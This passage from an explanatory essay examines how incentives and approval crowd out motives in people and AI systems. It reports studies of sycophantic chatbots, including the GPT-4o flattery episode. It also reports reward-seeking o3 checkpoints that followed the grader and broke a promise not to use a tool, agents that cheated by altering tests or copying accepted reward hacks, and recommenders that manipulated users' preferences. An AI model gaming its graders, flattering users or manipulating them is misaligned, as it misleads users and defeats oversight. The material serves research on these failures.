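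*Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) adds the categorical effect. This effect does all its damage as soon as a planner uses any incentive, so it does not weaken further increases in the subsidy. When the net benefit of extra contributions diminishes, the sophisticated planner therefore again uses a larger subsidy than the naive one. A planner who uses a strong incentive has not necessarily ignored people's motives.

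Those two papers leave out lasting changes in motives. In Hwang and Bowles's model of a far-sighted planner, parents pass on civic or selfish values partly according to how well each type does in life. A subsidy makes it less costly to be civic, but it also reduces the esteem civic people gain, because some selfish people now contribute too. The saving always outweighs the lost esteem, so the share of civic people rises.

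This model shows that lasting effects on motives need not be bad. In the two towns described earlier, a tiny subsidy could make people badly underestimate how civic their neighbors were. But here, esteem falls only because the subsidy has persuaded more people to contribute, so the loss can't exceed the gain that caused it. Which model better fits a given incentive depends on how badly people misjudge one another's reasons for contributing.

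Hwang and Bowles also note that civic people do many useful things that nobody can reward because nobody records them, such as being considerate to strangers in public places. Their planner does not count this benefit, and neither would an AI planner whose score covers only recorded contributions. If the AI planner's incentives weakened civic motives, its score would leave out some of the harm, however far ahead it looked.

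They suggest that an even more sophisticated planner would try to change how much crowding out occurs. The Athenians of Aristotle's time, for example, presented material rewards for public service as prizes. An AI planner could test many such presentations, but if it had a short horizon, it would keep those that raised contributions immediately, whether or not they preserved motives.

### Charging a system for changing people

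If the score leaves out motives, the obvious remedy is to include them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They judged recommended items by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough substitute for how people would change without the system.

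| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. By users' original standards, its recommendations were worthless. The penalized system, which gave equal weight to all three standards, got 30% less engagement, but its recommendations were much better by the other two standards.

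The penalized system's good results are partly unsurprising, because the researchers trained it on the same standards they used to judge it. They also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would benefit the system. More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when the system trained on a model of users learned from their past choices, without access to their true preferences.

That would be harder with incentives. One can learn something about what people like from their clicks, provided one knows roughly how preferences lead to clicks. But when people are paid to contribute, their contributions reflect both the payment and their motive, and outside the laboratory a planner can't easily separate the two.

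A penalty that is too small mostly delays the damage. Suppose the short-sighted planner in the illustration loses points for each unit of motive that its incentive destroys. At first, when the motive is 10, a penalty of 20 points per unit is just enough to make the planner choose no incentive. A penalty of 10 points per unit halves its initial incentive, from 5 to 2.5. But as the motive weakens, there is less of it to destroy, so the total penalty falls and the planner raises the incentive again. The incentive ends up near 4.5 and the motive at 1.8, barely above the 1.7 that remains with no penalty.

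Some changes in people's motives are not harmful. A volunteer may stop helping a charity after learning that it wastes money. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should take account of some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. A system that penalized every departure from people's initial preferences would try to keep those preferences fixed. It would be better to compare people with similar people who never had the incentive, because this allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But this comparison would still count a beneficial influence as a deviation.

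In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will shape what people want and propose to regulate how they do it. They want people's values to change only in ways those people endorse on reflection, and without manipulation. This is a sensible goal, but someone has to judge which changes meet it.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) try to avoid that judgment by allowing only policies that a person would prefer to inaction under every set of standards the person might come to hold. They find that this requirement can rule out everything except inaction. In the example of weekly ratings, people prefer the unpaid rule before they get used to payment and the paid rule afterward. Under this test, if the town has no payments now, the planner could not introduce them, even if they would greatly increase help for people in need.

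A simpler safeguard is to limit how much a system may change people, but the limit has to cover a long enough period. In the illustration, the motive never falls by more than 0.25 in one round, and each fall is less than 4% of its current level, so a limit of 4% per round would permit all the damage. A limit on the total change since the incentive began would eventually be reached, as long as someone was still measuring the motive.

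## What happens when people and AI models are rewarded with approval

Social media platforms show people others' approval as likes, and chatbot developers train their models to earn higher ratings from users. Researchers have studied how both practices change behavior but have seldom measured motives, so much of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

### Likes and outrage

People post again sooner when they have been getting more likes. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed over a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They modeled users as if they were rats pressing a lever for food. In their model, each post takes effort but waiting means missing likes, so the best interval between posts is shorter when likes are more frequent. On Instagram, the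 interval was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high rather than low. For about 70% of Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no influence.

Someone on an exciting vacation might post more and also get more likes, without the likes causing the posts. So the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the number of likes per post switched from 0–9 to 10–19, or the other way around. People took about 11% longer to post when likes were scarce. This is good evidence that likes change behavior, but it doesn't show that people's motives changed. The experiment had no group without likes, so we can't tell whether getting used to likes makes people less willing to post for other reasons.

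Likes can also affect what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people in total. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again.

People who expressed more outrage after receiving likes may have become angrier, or they may have learned what their audience enjoys. The study measured the outrage people expressed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It provides more evidence about norms. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* notes that people may also express more outrage when their friends or followers do. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is more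 common, users were less sensitive to likes, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. Perhaps they already knew what their group expected without the likes. But people who join such networks may also tend to express outrage whatever the response.

### When GitHub removed its streak counters

In May 2016, GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, removed two counters from its users' profiles without warning. The counters showed a developer's current and longest streaks of days with at least one contribution. Streaks were public and could impress colleagues or employers, though they weren't a direct form of approval such as a vote or a like. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

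| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with a single contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

The first row compares streaks that began in early 2016 and early 2017, and the others compare the year before the counter was removed with the year after. A streak required at least one contribution a day, so the fall in days with exactly one contribution suggests that some developers had been contributing just to continue their streaks. The weekend changes are very small, although a separate analysis of the weeks around the removal found a statistically significant drop.

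This resembles a withdrawal test but lacks a comparison group, because every developer lost the counters at once. We don't know how often they would have programmed if GitHub had never counted their streaks. Even if the counters had left all other motives intact, long streaks would have become rarer once the counters' direct effect ended. Developers as a whole also did not lose interest in programming. The weekend figures imply that total contributions rose by about 8% in the following year, though some of the developers joined only after the change.

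Among more than 1,600 developers who had signed up for a public challenge to program for 100 days in a row, many gave up right after GitHub's counters disappeared. But others still reached 100 days, and many of those stopped before day 105. They seem to have been pursuing their own goal, which they could do without the counter.

The clearest sign of a norm is that developers with long streaks tended to be connected to one another. A coefficient measures this tendency, with zero meaning that connections are unrelated to streaks. For streaks of at least 32 days, it fell from 0.045 to 0.021, and Moldon and colleagues conclude that developers had been imitating streaks they could see on their friends' profiles. However, the coefficient did not fall for streaks of at least 8 days. It also tends to be lower when fewer people have streaks, which may explain part of the fall for the longer streaks.

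### How ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter

With chatbots, users give the approval and the model is trained to obtain it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually automated and may combine several signals. If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a signal based on their ratings will favor flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

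Whether the model learns to flatter then depends on how much weight the developer gives the ratings. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the developer's main measure of quality and 5 on expected user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

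Something like this seems to have happened when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

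OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and looked at their ratings and how much they used the model. These tests showed no problem, and the company released the update despite some expert testers' concerns, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Counting thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to reveal a fault that users like. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

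The episode is limited evidence about the cause because the same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks these changes may have contributed in combination. It is also evidence only about the model's behavior, not about how flattery affects the people who receive it.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict was always that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models were available by mid-2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

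The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterward, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

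| Conflict | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither warm wording nor the supposed source of the reply made a significant difference to these ratings. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person in it. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after criticism, but in 50% after flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the flattering system again.

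So a developer who tuned a chatbot to raise these ratings could make people less willing to repair a relationship, without seeing any sign of it in the ratings. No existing experiment comes closer to showing approval rise while a prosocial intention falls. But the researchers used instructions rather than tuning the chatbots on ratings. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title, they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

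That design had no neutral chatbot and no group who had no conversation, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The ratings may also differ because people dislike being condemned, rather than because they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral baseline, and say that participants often took neutral replies as support.

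The experiments also don't show that flattery weakens the motive to make amends. Someone who apologizes whenever she thinks she was wrong has no reason to apologize after an adviser convinces her that she was right, even though her motive hasn't changed. In all three experiments, people's belief that they were right changed more than their willingness to make amends, which fits this explanation. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may have made it easier to overlook that person's side.

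This also isn't crowding out as economists define it, because nobody offered participants a reward for apologizing. The danger comes from a system optimized for approval that changes people's judgments in the process. One conversation with a flattering chatbot does little harm if the user later talks to a frank friend. Someone who consults one about every quarrel for a year might lose the habit of considering the other side, but these experiments followed people for only one session.

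### A model that follows its grader

Approval can also shape the behavior of AI models. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to score highly. The resulting behavior looks the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is influenced more by what it believes its grader prefers or by what it believes users prefer. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on different sets of them. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If the copy trained on the first set uses double marks in 80% of its programs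 and the other copy does so in 30%, the difference is 50 percentage points. A positive difference means that the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users', and a negative difference means the opposite.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more, whether it conflicted with the wishes of users, the wishes of OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

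Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
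|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it was more honest than the early one. Someone who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

This is better evidence of a changed motive than any of the studies of likes or chatbots, provided that "motive" just means what a model's behavior depends on. The researchers changed the models' beliefs about what earns reward, and their behavior changed accordingly. But the evidence comes from only one training run, mostly tested on short programming tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two other models on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by altering the tests that checked their code. These models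 showed a similar pattern. On short programming tasks, the average difference in the grader's favor was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. For the other, it was 15 points compared with 2.

These results do not show that concern for the grader displaced concern for users. If it had, we might expect the o3 versions to become less responsive to users relative to the invented European law used as a control. That comparison changed little during training, but it was fairly close throughout, so there may not have been much responsiveness to lose. Training seems to have added a strong influence from the grader more clearly than it removed an existing one, though the outcome is equally bad for users whose wishes conflict with the grader's.

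### Cheating that spreads once it is accepted

Approval can also change what AI models do without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are AI models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

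Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both the first agent and its teammates more likely to cheat. Experiments in which Vaid controlled what was in the record avoid this problem. For the model used in most of the study, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%. For two other models, cheating rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

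An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval accounted for some of the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Even without an example to copy, one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated, although these agents belonged to teams with an empty record.

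This looks more like a changed norm than a changed motive. Agents see from the record what others do and what the system approves of, and they act accordingly. Warnings from honest agents also worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label. People also break rules more readily when they see others do so.

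The effect lasted only while the record of what had happened remained in the agent's conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had been shown an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The underlying models never changed, so in the terms used for human preferences, the effect was state-dependent rather than endogenous. It could last longer if a company trained the model on the accepted cheats, because training would change the model itself.

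### How far the comparison with people goes

We can't directly observe motives in models or in people, but the word "motive" may still be a useful summary of behavior. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. When offered two of the tasks in a separate session, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher. Promising a $1,000 reward for a task raised its rating and made the models more likely to choose it, while telling them that effort was pointless had the opposite effect.

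However, the models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they could not do. Their answers may partly repeat how people write about motivation. We also can't learn about crowding out from the experiments, because the promised money was only a sentence in the instructions and could not change a model after the session ended.

The comparison with people works best for the planner's problem. A planner who scores only behavior can't tell whether a model is serving users or its grader, just as one who only counts blood donations can't tell whether donors are generous or want a bus pass. In both cases, researchers can learn more by changing what earns the reward and seeing whether behavior changes too. This is easier with models because researchers can give two copies of the same model opposite beliefs, whereas with humans they have to compare different people,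 or one person at different times.

Rewards act differently on people and AI models. For a blood donor, the direct effect of a payment is separate from its effect on other motives. In a model's training, the score is used to adjust the model rather than to pay it, strengthening whatever produced the high-scoring answer. The direct effect of the reward is a change in what the model tends to do, so there is nothing separate for it to crowd out.

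The explanations for crowding out in people, such as resentment of control or concern for reputation, don't necessarily apply to AI models either. None of these experiments shows that a model reacts to its score in these ways, so a model learning to follow its grader is not evidence that likes or payments will affect people the same way.

Models and people also differ in what happens after the reward stops. A person whose bonus ends can notice, feel cheated, and perhaps recover their old enthusiasm over the following months. A model doesn't change after its training ends, so the late version of o3 will respond to its beliefs about the grader in the same way in ten years, unless someone trains it again.

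## How to detect that motives are eroding

A planner can't detect eroding motives from the score it optimizes, because it keeps adjusting incentives to hold that score up. Suppose a town records 15 units of cooperation a month. That total could come from an incentive that contributes 5 units and a motive that contributes 10, or from an incentive that contributes 13 and a motive that contributes 2.

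Tuning can also break whatever link the score once had with motives. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of specialists from 15 online platforms, describes how this happens. Past experiments may show that changes which raise users' activity after 7 days usually raise it after 60 days too. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, 7-day activity goes up but no longer predicts 60-day activity. Similarly, the hours people volunteer are a fair sign of how much they care only as long as nobody pays them for those hours.

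A useful test needs either behavior that the planner isn't paying for or a good estimate of what the payment would achieve by itself.

### Comparing behavior with a prediction

The separability test relies on such an estimate. The tester predicts how people would behave if the incentive changed their payoffs but not their original motive. If people cooperate less than predicted, the incentive may have weakened that motive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes used this test to find a shortfall in Irlenbusch and Ruchala's experiment, where a bonus for the highest contributor had appeared to work.

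The test works while the incentive is in force, so nobody has to lose a payment. But an error in the prediction or a change in what people expect of one another would look the same as erosion. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes add that very large rewards can make people too tense to perform well, which seems to have happened in three experiments by Ariely and colleagues.

A tester doesn't need to predict how people will respond to an incentive if it is too weak to change what a selfish person would do. If people then behave differently than they do with no incentive, something other than payoffs must be the cause. The weak fines and bonuses in the St. Gallen gift-exchange experiments provide such a test, and the effort of workers who started under these incentives was not clearly related to their pay.

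To check whether this could be chance, Gächter and colleagues drew 500 random samples of 77 contracts from workers who had not yet faced any incentives. In these samples, an extra 100 points of wage brought 3.15 more units of effort on average, compared with only 0.44 under the weak incentives. The relationship was statistically significant in 98% of the samples. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but unreasonable demands might. Most of the weak incentives were too weak because the employer had asked for too much effort, and workers gave the minimum more often when employers asked for more.

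### Taking the incentive away

A withdrawal test would show erosion if people who had lost the incentive cooperated less than people who never had it. Comparing people only with their own earlier behavior would have missed the harm to the fixed partners in St. Gallen.

The timing of the measurement matters too. In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, Goswami (2016) asked people to choose 30 times between solving a math problem and watching a video. After 8 unpaid choices, some participants earned a small reward for each of the next 10 times they chose math, and the last 12 choices were again unpaid. Just after the reward ended, these participants chose math less often than the control group, but they soon returned to their starting level or exceeded it. A researcher who measured only the first few choices after the reward ended would have reported a loss of interest.

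Goswami thinks people wanted a break after working harder than usual. The drop was smaller when the task was easier and when the reward was larger. The smaller drop after larger rewards also suggests that disappointment wasn't the main cause, since losing more money should disappoint people more. But a need for a break can't explain why the nursery school children in Lepper's experiment drew less one or two weeks after earning their certificates. The task, solving math problems, also helped nobody else, so a lost willingness to help others might not recover as quickly. A planner should measure several times after the incentive ends, and decide beforehand which measurement will count.

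Removing an incentive can also change behavior because of what people infer from it. They may think the town has run out of money, no longer values their help, or now trusts them to help without pay. The planner can reduce this problem by announcing the end date when the incentive begins, and can test for it by giving randomly chosen groups different explanations for the removal. If cooperation depends heavily on the explanation, part of what looks like lost motivation is a reaction to what people think the removal means.

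Habit creates the opposite error, as it did on the village path. The planner should therefore also measure cooperation after something has interrupted the routine, or in a setting where people have no routine.

A third problem is that people leave. Suppose 50 residents would each give 8 coins without payment and another 50 would give 2, an average of 5. A payment scheme then reduces each resident's unpaid giving by 1 coin, which lowers the average to 4. If 30 of the less generous residents leave when the payments end, the average among those who remain is 5.3, so the scheme appears to have made people more generous even though it reduced everyone's giving. The planner should therefore follow everyone originally assigned to each group. If it can't reach those who left, it can count them as giving nothing, which yields an average of 3.7, slightly below the true average of 4 but much closer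 to it than 5.3.

### Tasks that earn nothing

A planner can also look for erosion without removing any incentives, by observing cooperation that it neither rewards nor scores. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups of four play two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. The games were identical except that in one, anyone who contributed less than a required minimum lost all their earnings from that game for the round. A control group played both games without this rule.

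People contributed more than the control group to the game without the rule, whereas they should have contributed less if enforcement had eroded their motives. The increase was 30% to 40% as large as in the game with the rule. After the rule ended, they still contributed more than the control group, even when playing with strangers. They also expected others to give more and were more willing to match what others gave. So this kind of test can detect crowding in as well as crowding out.

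When the required minimum rose gradually, the increase in the unregulated game grew over time, whether groups had voted for it or the experimenters had imposed it. How quickly a rule tightens may therefore matter, as well as who chose it.

Cooperation on an unrewarded task can fall for reasons other than lost motivation. People may have less time after the paid work. If they care only about the total contributed, they may also feel that the enforced game has already provided enough. Higher cooperation could be a habit carried over from a nearly identical game. It would help to use several tasks, including some that look nothing like the paid one. In a town that pays residents to clear paths, these might be returning a lost wallet or helping a neighbor fill in a form.

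### Asking about norms and expectations

Behavior alone may not show whether a norm has changed, so researchers also ask what people consider appropriate. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2008) describe a choice to raters who are not making it. The raters judge each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This gives them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own.

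Krupka and Weber tried this on two versions of a game in which one person decides how to split $10. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, both people start with $5 and the decider can also take from the other person. Raters thought it was worse to end up with most of the money by taking it than by keeping it, even though the final amounts were the same.

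In their model, the value of an action to a person is

*V*(money earned) + γ × *N*(action),

where *V* is how much the person values the money, *N* is how appropriate others think the action is, and γ (gamma) is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. The ratings measure only *N*. If an incentive lowers γ, people will still know what they ought to do but will be less inclined to do it. Evidence of this would be stable ratings combined with a weaker link between ratings and behavior.

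Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison with 751 Americans and got the same qualitative result. However, about half of those using Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. Asking people to rate the actions, without paying them to match other people's ratings, produced a larger difference between the two games and predicted real choices better. A planner who uses Krupka and Weber's method might therefore miss a small change in norms.

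Huffman and colleagues warn that unpaid answers may be less honest on controversial subjects. For example, residents who want a volunteering payment to continue may say that everyone still feels a duty to help. Some of the raters should have nothing to gain from the scheme, and the planner should check the raters' answers against behavior.

Expectations are easier to check. Researchers can pay people for accurately guessing how much others will give, as Fischbacher and Gächter did. If the guesses fall but people would still give as much as before in response to any given amount from others, they have lost confidence in others but kept their motive.

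### Holdout groups and forecasts

A permanent holdout is a randomly chosen group that never receives the incentive. Online platforms use a similar method to measure the combined effect of many changes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a test in which Netflix kept some members on an old version of its recommendation system while others received a series of updates. Netflix periodically runs such tests on a small fraction of its members.

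Holdouts can reveal effects that short trials miss. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the ranking rules that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. According to Sigerson and colleagues, such reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But two months is a short time for motives to change, and these experiments measured use of a service rather than willingness to help anyone.

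An effect can grow or shrink a lot over time without changing direction. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), assigning users to receive reminder videos changed their night-time use of an app by 13.8% in the first period but only 3.6% in the last.

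A holdout alone can't show whether motives have weakened, because everyone outside it still faces the incentive. The planner also has to remove the incentive from a random part of the paid group and compare those people with the holdout. The groups should live or work apart if possible, because a resident who gets nothing while the neighbors are paid may feel cheated or start to think that only a fool helps for free. Either reaction would lower cooperation in the holdout and make the harm from payment look smaller than it is.

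If an AI planner changes its incentives every week, the holdout measures the effect of having the planner for a year, and the tester may not be able to tell which incentive caused it.

Since holdouts take so long, platforms also try to forecast later effects from early ones. A common method, the surrogate index, uses past records to predict a later outcome from early behavior. It assumes that two people with the same early behavior have the same prospects, even if only one received the treatment. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, point out that this assumption can fail when the treatment continues. It is especially risky when motives are at stake. Two people who each helped for 10 hours, one for money and one for nothing, have the same record but may behave very differently once the money stops.

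Hartog and colleagues propose predicting a new experiment's long-term effect by learning from past experiments instead of past individuals. They take the new experiment's average effect on each early day, look for older experiments whose effects followed a similar path, and base the prediction on those. They tested the method on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting effects on day 55 from the first 20 days.

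In principle, a planner could use this method to forecast erosion. The planner would need many past experiments that ended an incentive and then measured unpaid cooperation, and none of the research described here provides them. Some of those experiments would also have to involve harmful incentives. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are clearly bad, so their long experiments contain few examples of serious harm. Forecasts also work poorly for a new kind of treatment. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

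### A rising price for the same cooperation

A planner that must meet a target may need increasingly strong incentives as motives weaken. In the two-variable illustration, the incentive had to double in about 20 rounds to hold cooperation at 15. The planner can easily track the cost of each unit of cooperation, since it already records its payments and the behavior.

Costs can also rise for many other reasons. Prices go up, the easy work gets done first, people learn to hold out for a better offer, and the novelty of a reward may wear off. To narrow down the cause, the planner can offer the same incentive to randomly chosen people who have never received one. If they respond as strongly as the first recipients did, neither inflation nor harder work is a good explanation, and something about the long-term recipients must have changed. That change could still be bargaining or lost novelty,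 so the planner should then run a withdrawal test.

A fall in spending on incentives does not prove that motives are safe from erosion. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the planner's payments fell almost to zero while cooperation still depended on its threat to punish.

### Separating lost motive from lost trust

Effort in a gift-exchange game can fall because employers offer less or because workers give less in return for the same offer. To tell which, a tester needs the average wage after the incentives end, the share of workers who give the minimum effort of 1, and the average effort of the rest. Expected effort at a given wage is then

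(share at the minimum × 1) + (share above the minimum × their average effort).

Among strangers in St. Gallen who had begun with incentives, employers later offered an average wage of about 65 points. Gächter and colleagues estimate that at this wage, 86.1% of workers gave the minimum and the others gave 3.1. Expected effort was therefore 0.861 + 0.139 × 3.1, or 1.29. In the group with no history of incentives, it was 2.71 at that group's own average wage. (Actual average effort was higher in both groups, because the occasional high wage brought in a lot of effort.)

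To divide this gap of about 1.4 units, we need to know how each group of workers would have responded to the other group's wages. The published estimates imply roughly the following efforts.

| Wage offered | Workers with no history of incentives | Workers who began with incentives |
|---|---|---|
| About 65, the average after incentives | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| About 130, the average with no incentives | 2.7 | 2.1 |

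If the incentives had affected only employers, the lower wage would have reduced effort from 2.7 to 1.5, which is 1.2 of the 1.4 units lost. If employers had kept offering 130, the change in workers alone would have reduced effort to 2.1, and the lower wage would account for only the remaining 0.8 units. Lost trust, in the form of lower wages, therefore accounts for between just over half and about five-sixths of the loss, depending on which change we count first. This supports Gächter and colleagues' conclusion that lower wages caused most of the loss, though the workers' share is not trivial.

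Starting with incentives may also have made workers respond less to higher wages. When Gächter and colleagues allowed the link between wages and effort to differ between the groups, an extra 100 points of wage drew about 1.2 units less effort from workers who had begun with incentives than from the others. This estimate covers only workers who gave more than the minimum effort, and the kinds of workers who did so may differ between the groups. A new experiment could avoid part of this problem by having a computer assign wages at random, so that both groups face the same offers. The experimenter could then measure employers' trust separately by paying them to guess how much effort a given wage will bring.

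### A trial with no referee at the end

A few changes would turn the Democratic AI experiment into a withdrawal test. In the original, groups never went back to playing without a planner, which players knew as a referee. A new version could give every player 10 coins a round and assign groups at random to two conditions.

| Stage | AI-designed rule | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10 | Equal division, no referee | Equal division, no referee |
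| Rounds 11–30 | AI-designed rule | Equal division, no referee |
| Before round 31 | Guesses and contribution plans | Guesses and contribution plans |
| Rounds 31–40 | Equal division, no referee | Equal division, no referee |

The instructions would say at the start that the session has several parts and that a computer has chosen the rules at random. Players would then have less reason to see the referee's departure as a judgment on them.

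Before round 31, players would guess how much a new set of partners will contribute, with pay for accurate guesses. They would also state how much they would give for each possible average contribution by those partners, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, and the computer would carry out some of these plans for real money. If players who had the AI-designed rule made lower guesses than other players but similar plans, the rule would have reduced their trust in others. Less generous plans would suggest a weaker motive. Asking about new partners keeps old grudges and loyalties from affecting the answers.

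The main outcome would be the average contribution in the last ten rounds. The researchers should also report the first few of these rounds separately, in case of a brief drop like the one Goswami found.

The control group has a weakness, because contributions under equal division usually decline. After 30 rounds, its members may be giving so little that players coming from the AI-designed rule could hardly give less. Those players might even give more, simply because they had not just spent 20 rounds watching others free ride. A second control group could do a solitary task during rounds 11 to 30. It would never have a referee either, but it would reach the final stage without that discouraging experience.

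The trial must be large enough to detect a modest loss, such as 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of contributions is 3 coins, that is 0.9 of a coin. Suppose the researchers use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size. If every player acted independently, each condition would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174 people.

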